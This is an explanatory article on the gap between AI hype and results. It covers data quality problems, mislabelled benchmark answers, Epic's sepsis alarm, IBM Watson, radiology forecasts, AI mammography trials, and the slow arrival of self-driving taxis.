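- Undeclared consumers, meaning people or programs that use a model's output without its owner planning for them: researchers fed Google's estimates into their own flu forecasts, which then inherited the errors.
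- Changes in the outside world: swine flu arrived in spring.

Ordinary software has some of these problems too, but they are often easier to notice. If someone moves a database column, a program that reads it will often crash and get fixed, whereas the flu model kept producing plausible percentages.

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people who were developing AI in fields where mistakes can hurt someone, such as health, farming and road safety. Of these, 23 were in India, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that sets off a series of further problems later. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

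| What started the cascade | Share of practitioners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world changed or was messier than the training data | 54.7% | Bad weather moves a traffic camera, and the system stops detecting violations |
| Developers didn't know enough about the subject | 43.4% | A system predicts where poachers will strike from records that omit most attacks |
| People had conflicting incentives | 32.1% | The partners who collect the data gain little from doing it carefully |
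| Organisations documented their data poorly | 20.8% | A team throws away data that it can't interpret |

In the poaching project, patrollers who knew the area told the developers that the model's predictions were wrong. Acting on those predictions could have sent scarce patrols to the wrong places and left poachers free to work elsewhere. Before anyone built the model, the patrollers could have pointed out that attacks were missing from the data, but the developers only found out after they had put the model into use.

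The 92% is not an estimate for AI projects in general, because Sambasivan and colleagues recruited participants partly through personal contacts, deliberately chose difficult fields, and relied on participants' memories. Many of the projects also had no existing data, and 74% of the practitioners had to collect some from scratch. An online shop that predicts which customers will return has an easier job, since its website records every purchase in the same format.

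The finding about delay probably applies more widely. Problems that started in the physical world sometimes took two or three years to appear, almost always after a system was in use. A six-month pilot on freshly cleaned data would end long before those problems appeared. A company could then approve a system because the pilot went well, without learning what the system would cost to maintain.

Sambasivan and colleagues consider most data cascades avoidable, but they found that practitioners got little reward for avoiding them. Practitioners said new models led to publications and jobs, while careful work on data was slow and went unnoticed. Several said their university courses used clean practice data and taught them little about collecting their own.

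### Wrong answers in the test

Developers usually judge a machine learning model by its score on a test set, a collection of examples with known answers. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked the answers in ten of the most widely used test sets for *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) and found that, on average, at least 3.3% of the answers were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches. It was about 6% for ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs.

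Northcutt and his colleagues used software to find labels that a trained model considered unlikely, then showed each one to five paid workers. For ImageNet, the software flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, so people had to check only 11% of them, and the workers confirmed that 2,916 had bad labels. Any wrong label the software missed stayed in the test set uncounted, so the study's average error rate of 3.3% is a minimum. Northcutt and Athalye worked for Cleanlab, which makes software for finding such errors, but they published all the errors online for anyone to check.

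Wrong labels matter most when a model learns to repeat them. Imagine a test with 100 images, of which six have wrong labels:

| | Matches with the 94 good labels | Matches with the 6 wrong labels | Measured score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 0, because it gives the true answer | 90 | 96 |
| Model B | 88 | 6 | 94 | 88 |

Model B scores higher on the test although it makes three times as many mistakes. It could have learned to reproduce the test's labelling errors if the people who labelled the training images had made the same ones.

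This example is deliberately extreme. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the real test sets, the ranking of the models didn't change, but larger models repeated wrong labels more often than smaller ones. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the small model ResNet-18 would beat its larger relative ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%. Companies' data is often messier than a famous research collection, so a company is more likely than a university laboratory to pick the wrong model this way.

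### Training data and a company's own data

In the examples so far, the people who built a model generally had to find the data to train it. Generative AI has changed that for most companies. A developer such as OpenAI or Google trains a language model once, and thousands of customers then use it without seeing the training data. But those customers still need data of their own.

An insurer that wants a language model to answer customers' questions about their policies has to supply its current policy documents, although the developer has already paid for the data used to train the model in English. If the insurer's files contain three undated versions of the same policy, even an excellent model may quote the wrong one. The insurer also needs a few hundred questions with reliable answers to test the system before customers use it. If 6% of those answers are wrong, the test can mark correct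 responses as errors, as happens with ImageNet.

AI developers can spread the cost of training data across their customers. They now pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade training examples. If a specialist earns $100 an hour and needs an hour for each example, 10,000 examples cost $1 million. That would be far too much for most single uses, but for a developer with a million business customers it is $1 per customer. An insurer can't share the cost of sorting out its own policies with anyone. Better training data can therefore make models improve quickly for all customers while individual companies still take years to organize their files.

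BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reports a Gartner finding that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI. That year, Gartner named "AI-ready data" and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, as the two fastest-rising entries on its AI chart. According to BigDATAwire, fewer than half of organisations had formal policies for tracking who could use their data or who was responsible for it.

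The 43% is a weak measure of how much bad data holds back adoption, because it is based on the organisations' own opinions and "ready" can mean almost anything. Using a chatbot to improve the wording of an email requires no company data, while an agent that issues refunds needs accurate records of orders, payments and returns. A company could truthfully call its data ready for the first job but not the second, yet a survey question about "AI" in general allows only one answer. Gartner also sells advice to companies that worry about their data. Hospitals have particular difficulty with data quality because their records differ from one institution to the next.

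### How much cleaning language models can save

How much money companies could save by automating this work depends on how long it takes now. A popular claim is that data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data. The sources are poor. They are mostly surveys in which people guess how they divide their working time, and some come from companies that sell data preparation tools or services. Some versions reach 80% only by including time spent finding and collecting data. Sambasivan and colleagues say more cautiously that developers often spend "inordinate amounts of time" on data.

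The share of project time spent cleaning data greatly affects how much time software can save. Software that halves cleaning time shortens the whole project by 40% if cleaning takes 80% of it, but by only 15% if cleaning takes 30%. A company can find out which figure is closer to its own by recording its staff's hours on a few projects, which would be more useful to it than any of the surveys.

In 2018, *Biocuration* judged that automatic methods weren't yet good enough to replace expert curators because they missed too many of the relevant facts in articles and got too many others wrong. That judgment is badly out of date, since language models can now read an article, fill in a database entry and write the code to clean a table in minutes. Checking the results is increasingly the main expense.

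If a language model drafted EcoCyc's entries for $1 each, and a curator could check a draft in a quarter of the time it takes to write one, checking would cost about $55 and the total cost per article would fall from $219 to $56. If curators checked only one draft in ten, the average would fall to about $6.50. But if 5% of the drafts contained a mistake, about 86 faulty articles a year would then enter the database unchecked. At the curators' own error rate of 1.4%, the number would be about 27. If the model's error rate fell below 1.4%, there would be little reason to check every draft.

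Cheaper curation could also increase the total amount of work. At $6.50 an article, EcoCyc could afford to cover many articles it now leaves out, and each would add material that may need correcting later. The corrections would also be cheaper, provided the model can identify which entries have become wrong.

Sometimes a language model can't explain a change in the data, because the necessary information isn't there. A model that looks through the sales files of the shop whose tills began to include tax might well detect that prices jumped on a particular day in 2012. It could suggest a change in tax treatment, a price rise or a new range of products as the explanation. If the programmer has left and nobody kept the old map function, the shop may have to check paper receipts to find out which it was.

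## Machine learning in medicine

Machine learning first appeared on Gartner's main chart in 2015, as big data left it. According to KDnuggets' *Gartner 2015 Hype Cycle*, Gartner placed machine learning already past the peak, so the chart never showed expectations rising. Expectations had risen a long way in medicine, where hospitals hold huge numbers of scans and records and a small gain in accuracy can save lives. IBM promised software that would advise doctors on cancer treatment, and a leading AI researcher said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Cross reported in *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in* (2020) that by 2019 the cardiologist Eric Topol, an AI enthusiast, thought the hype had "far exceeded the state of AI science".

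### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011, when it beat two champions at the American quiz show Jeopardy!, and IBM then adapted it for hospitals. Doctors entered a cancer patient's details, and Watson for Oncology suggested treatments and showed supporting articles.

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the system largely on hypothetical patients, using their own recommendations as the right answers. It therefore learned what specialists at one hospital would advise, which may differ from what helps patients live longest. Comparing its drug choices with those of a hospital abroad couldn't show which were right when they differed, or whether the software improved care even if they mostly agreed.

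The best-known Watson failure involved a different system, the "Oncology Expert Advisor" for lung cancer and leukaemia. IBM worked on it with the University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. It was supposed to analyse medical records, offer advice on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on the project before putting it on hold.

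The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reported that a university audit found MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules. MD Anderson had awarded most of the contracts without competition, according to a news article reposted by MacSurfer. The project also bypassed the hospital's normal approval process for computer systems. Its leader, Lynda Chin, was married to the hospital's president.

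The auditors examined how MD Anderson bought its $62.1 million AI advisor. They did not assess how well it worked, although people often cite the figure as the price of an AI that gave bad advice. The hospital had also moved to new electronic records software, and nobody had connected the advisor to it, so the advisor lacked current records and would have been of little use even if it had been excellent.

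IBM largely left the business in 2022, when it sold most of Watson Health's data and software to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Epic supplies records software to more than half of American hospitals, which made it much easier for the company to introduce a machine learning model there. In 2018 it released a model that warns of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. The model calculated a risk score every 15 minutes from data already in the patient's record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside Epic had published a thorough test.

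*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

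Their figures give the following counts at the alert threshold the hospital used:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already given antibiotics in time in most of the cases the model detected. It detected 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

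### Why the accuracy fell

Epic had used 405,000 patient encounters to develop and check the model, so a shortage of data wasn't the problem. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. He said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

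The first version also used antibiotic orders to calculate its score. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics. The score jumps at 2.15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 5 pm. The jump would count as almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Singh said the two groups had defined sepsis differently, so Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore came from the stricter test and would probably have appeared even in the hospitals where Epic developed the model.

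The accuracy of Epic's sepsis prediction model varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases at two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Accuracy also depends on how common sepsis is and how complicated the patients' illnesses are. When patients are very sick, many without sepsis also have a fever and a racing heart, so these signs are less useful for identifying sepsis.

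Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short*) that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. Changing the threshold also wouldn't have affected the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

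Epic's argument was stronger when it compared the model with the simple scores that hospitals would otherwise use. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company said its model caught more cases than SIRS, a common score, while raising alerts for 27% fewer patients. That figure came from Epic's own analysis. A hospital in Colorado had similarly found that the model raised 19% fewer alerts than another score.

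### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version uses an international definition of sepsis and depends less on antibiotic orders. Epic also began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

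These changes helped. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

Most alerts were still false. The table applies the published rates for two of the sites to 10,000 encounters, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

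| | Oregon Health & Science University | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Cases of sepsis | 640 | 180 |
| Cases caught | 384 | 108 |
| False alarms | 1,123 | 393 |
| Correct alerts, as a share of all alerts | 25% | 22% |

The model is better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts there are correct because sepsis is rarer. A hospital that chose its software by AUC alone could get more false alerts than it expected.

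Hospitals also needed different alert thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases: a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. The study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. It also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

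Hospitals have been slow to switch to the new version. In August 2025, three years after it came out, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, while more than 100 still had the old one.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Models that read scans can fail by learning patterns unrelated to the disease. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers rushed to build models to diagnose it from chest scans. Roberts and colleagues reviewed this work in 2021 and found that none of the models was fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data.

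Some studies took their Covid scans from adults and their comparison scans from young children. A model could then get a nearly perfect score by learning to tell adults from children. If a hospital used that model on 100 adults, ten of whom had Covid, it might label all 100 as infected. Other researchers combined public collections that overlapped, so the same scan could appear in both the training data and the test data.

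Ordinary products have milder versions of these problems. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), reports that a model's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, whose equipment and record-keeping may differ. Among 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Training datasets also tend to leave out blurred scans and ambiguous diagnoses, the cases where doctors most need help. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

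### Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main inventors of modern machine learning, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years have passed, and American hospitals can't find enough radiologists. Most of the figures below come from *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic's staff numbers come from *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* (The Decoder), and the figures for training places come from *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (Synthesis Health, 2026).

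| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists in the US | up about 10% in ten years |
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic | from about 260 in 2016 to more than 400 in 2025 |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Caseload | up 25% between 2018 and early 2025 |
| Job advertisements | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days |
| Training places in diagnostic radiology | 1,241 in 2026, 31 more than in 2025 |

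Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He still thought he had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI. The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton spoke in 2016, distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice.

The prediction has held up better than the advice to stop training radiologists. By 2017 a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, at least on a standard test. But most later products look for one finding in one type of scan, while a radiologist sees hundreds of different problems. Following the advice would have done real harm, because radiology training often takes five or six years. A halt in 2016 would have cut off the supply of new radiologists from about 2021,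 in the middle of a shortage.

Reading scans is also only part of the job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest supervising scans, teaching, and talking to other doctors and patients. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to read a scan, while the amount of every kind of work grows by 25%. For every 100 hours of work before, there would then be:

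Reading: 36 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 22.5 hours

Everything else: 64 × 1.25 = 80 hours

The total is 102.5 hours, slightly more than before. For a radiologist who works from home and spends 90% of the time reading scans, the same calculation gives 68.75 hours, so the hospital would need almost a third fewer of these radiologists. The 36% figure is old and comes from hospital staff, so it may be a poor guide to the profession today.

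Faster reading can also increase the number of scans, because doctors order more when they get the results sooner. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT scans, and none of them lost their jobs. Across the United States, the amount of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage have added to demand since then, so it's hard to tell how much of the recent growth is due to AI.

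Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that AI detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check which of its findings are real.

### The first computer aids for mammograms

American radiologists had already used software for two decades to look for breast cancer, with poor results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the software in 1998, after trials in which radiologists did better with it than without it. From 2001, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid an extra $7 for each screening mammogram read with its help. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74% of mammograms.

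Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had introduced software to help read them. Doctors at those seven ordered 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers than before. In 2018, Medicare stopped paying extra for the software's use.

Doctors may have trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read mammograms with its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group found 68% in the same images without them. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, which suggests that the doctors took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the breast was healthy.

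This software was used on three-quarters of mammograms, far above the adoption rate of about 30% at which Linden and Fenn's plateau of productivity begins, but its measured benefit to patients was close to zero.

### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence for medical AI also comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

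AI support cut the number of readings by 44%, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. If two radiologists each read the mammograms of 100 women, they do 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, which is one reading for each woman and a second for about 12 of them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. They cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and they show what screening has missed. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

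| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that screening with AI support was not much worse than normal screening. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly met the standard but doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the difference could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

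The gain in sensitivity is more certain but harder to interpret. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have grown and become harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra tumours were small but invasive. Only longer follow-up, ideally with data on deaths, can show whether the panel is right.

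Even with these doubts, MASAI's result is much better than any from the older software. Radiologists found at least as many cancers with little more than half the readings, and the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

The software has changed since the trial finished enrolling women in 2022. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version MASAI used with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening.

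### Hospitals in 2026

Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in breast screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says this mostly requires connecting the software to existing computer systems. It also helps that screening produces similar images of the same body part, and that Sweden already used two readers, one of whom the software can often replace.

Britain wants its own evidence first. A Cambridge-led breast screening trial will invite nearly 700,000 women and use AI alongside radiologists, BriefTea's *Cambridge trials AI as second reader for NHS breast screening* reported in November 2026. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

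Another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to pick out women who had a clear mammogram but a high risk of cancer. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who didn't. Much of that benefit must come from the MRI scan itself. To find out how much the AI adds, researchers would have to compare it with another way of choosing the women, such as by breast density.

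The evidence for generative AI is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software points out something in an image. Researchers can check such a finding with a biopsy. A language model that suggests diagnoses and a treatment plan is much harder to score, because good doctors may disagree about the right answer.

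Hospitals can use generative AI for paperwork without settling that question. Rad AI sells software that drafts the conclusions of radiologists' reports, and the radiologist can correct the draft before signing it. Its co-founder, Jeff Chang, says the software saves close to an hour per shift. Chang used to read 150 to 200 studies a night, and at that pace an hour is about 20 seconds per study. This is a supplier's estimate, but it's plausible. Researchers are also using language models to look for signs of sepsis in doctors' notes, which contain suspicions that never appear in the numerical part of the record.

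### Payment and liability

A better model would have fixed much of what was wrong with Epic's first sepsis alarm, but it would not have fixed MD Anderson's purchasing or connected the Oncology Expert Advisor to the hospital's new records. A correct alert also helps only if staff respond to it. MetroHealth tested Epic's first model on its own patients, tried it out in live care, and planned who would receive each alert and what they would do next. Elsewhere, doctors learned to ignore the alerts or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* (2026).

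Payment rules can spread bad software, as Medicare's extra $7 did, but they can also hold back good software. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Suppose a model could read a scan for $1 as accurately as a radiologist who charges $50. The hospital would still need the radiologist to get paid, so using the model would add $1 to its costs.

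Insurers are another obstacle. Mistaken diagnoses account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Many malpractice policies therefore cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and one insurer has a clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

The FDA also demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. An autonomous product must detect and reject images it can't interpret. A developer that retrains an approved model needs new approval, so hospitals often use a version older than the best one available.

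IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, has met these conditions. The FDA allows it to work without a doctor, but only for adults not already diagnosed with such damage and only when the photographs are sharp enough. If they aren't, it stops and refers the patient to a specialist. Its maker carries liability insurance and promises to compensate a clinic for the software's mistakes if the clinic has followed the FDA's instructions.

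## Self-driving cars

In August 2015, Gartner dropped big data from its main chart and moved self-driving cars to the peak of inflated expectations. It called them "embryonic" but noted that all the major carmakers had them in their near-term plans. *The most hyped emerging technology of 2015* (Korosec, 2015) reported that Gartner expected mainstream adoption in five to ten years, with limited uses such as low-speed city driving coming first. Gartner was right that limited uses would come first but too optimistic about the timing. In late 2026, driverless taxis operate in some American and Chinese cities, but no car on sale can drive itself everywhere.

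### Five promises

Many companies were more optimistic than Gartner.

| Company and date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A car without a steering wheel or pedals, in a ride service by 2021 | Ford never launched it |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years | Human drivers still provided almost all of them in 2021 |
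| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at large scale in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022, in part of San Francisco |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars within a few years, enough for about a million rides a day | Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat |

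People remember the boldest promises, so this table probably makes the industry's forecasting look worse than it was on average. Like Hinton's forecast for radiology, these promises were more accurate about the direction of change than its timing. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, the same number it announced in 2018.

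### Why the last few situations took so long

A car encounters common situations, such as traffic lights and lane changes, thousands of times a day, so developers soon have plenty of examples. Examples of rare situations, such as a mattress falling off a truck or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, are much harder to collect. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car regularly encounters one, and it has to handle every one safely.

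Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, and each occurs once every 10 million miles on average. A car then meets one about every 1,000 miles. Suppose also that the developers need to see each kind only once to teach the car to handle it.

| Miles driven by the fleet | Rare situations it has already met | Average distance between new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 12% | 1,100 miles |
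| 10 million | 63% | 2,700 miles |
| 50 million | 99% | 148,000 miles |

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. In this example, a fleet with that much experience would meet something new every 1,100 miles, and driving almost eight times as far would only increase that distance to 2,700 miles. But a 20-mile demonstration ride would nearly always go well, which helps explain why executives and reporters thought the technology was almost ready.

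The real problem is easier in that developers can simulate situations and a car can apply what it learned from one to another. It's also harder, because there is no end to the rare situations and some occur much less than once in 10 million miles.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

Deaths are also rare events, so even a very safe car needs an enormous amount of driving to prove that it is safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, its developer needs a distance that a driver with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of completing without a death:

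n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google had driven 1.3 million miles, the most of any developer at the time. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions. Human drivers as a group would have about a 90% chance of driving that far without a death.

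Any death during the test raises the distance required.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a death rate below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Small improvements are the hardest to prove. A fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of passing the test. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. A fleet with no injuries would need only about 4 million miles to pass.

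Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that their calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage, including the many precautions that every developer takes, which are also evidence of safety. But the post agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand.

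### Uber, Argo AI and Cruise

The first serious setback came in March 2018, when one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up, in 2017, and Volkswagen later committed $2.6 billion in cash and assets. The two companies closed it in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off, and Ford moved its money to systems that assist a human driver.

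Cruise failed because of a single accident and how the company responded to it. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software hadn't detected that this one was different.

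California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of not showing officials the footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the business since 2016.

eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* puts Waymo's weekly rides at 10,000 in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. Investors and carmakers who gave up in those years had good reasons to doubt their own projects, but the use of driverless taxis rose about 25-fold over the same period.

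### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By October 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities and had announced services in London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026).

Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size in each city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports estimates Bloomberg made in September. These are the six largest fleets.

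| Area | Cars | Service area, square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | more than 1,200 | more than 330 |
| Los Angeles | more than 900 | about 120 |
| Phoenix | more than 500 | about 350 |
| Austin | more than 300 | about 150 |
| Atlanta | more than 200 | about 100 |
| Miami | more than 200 | about 100 |

About two-thirds of the fleet was therefore in the first three areas. Waymo had only a few dozen cars in Denver, where service had just opened.

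The best figures on use come from California, where companies must report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That was 50% more than a year earlier but about 8% above the weekly peak in April, so growth has slowed in Waymo's oldest large market outside Phoenix.

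Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. Amazon's Zoox opened a robotaxi service in Las Vegas in 2025 using a vehicle with no steering wheel, four years after the deadline Ford had set itself for producing one. In China, the search company Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about Waymo's weekly number six months earlier. Its competitor Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis that November and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026.

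Driverless taxis are still a tiny part of all driving. Waymo (2026) says its cars now cover more than 4 million miles a week. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 14,000. By Linden and Fenn's thresholds, that share puts driverless taxis no further than the start of the slope of enlightenment.

### How the crash rates compare

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the best independent comparison of self-driving cars with human drivers. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial contact during the study period, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. To account for this difference, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable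 person would have reported.

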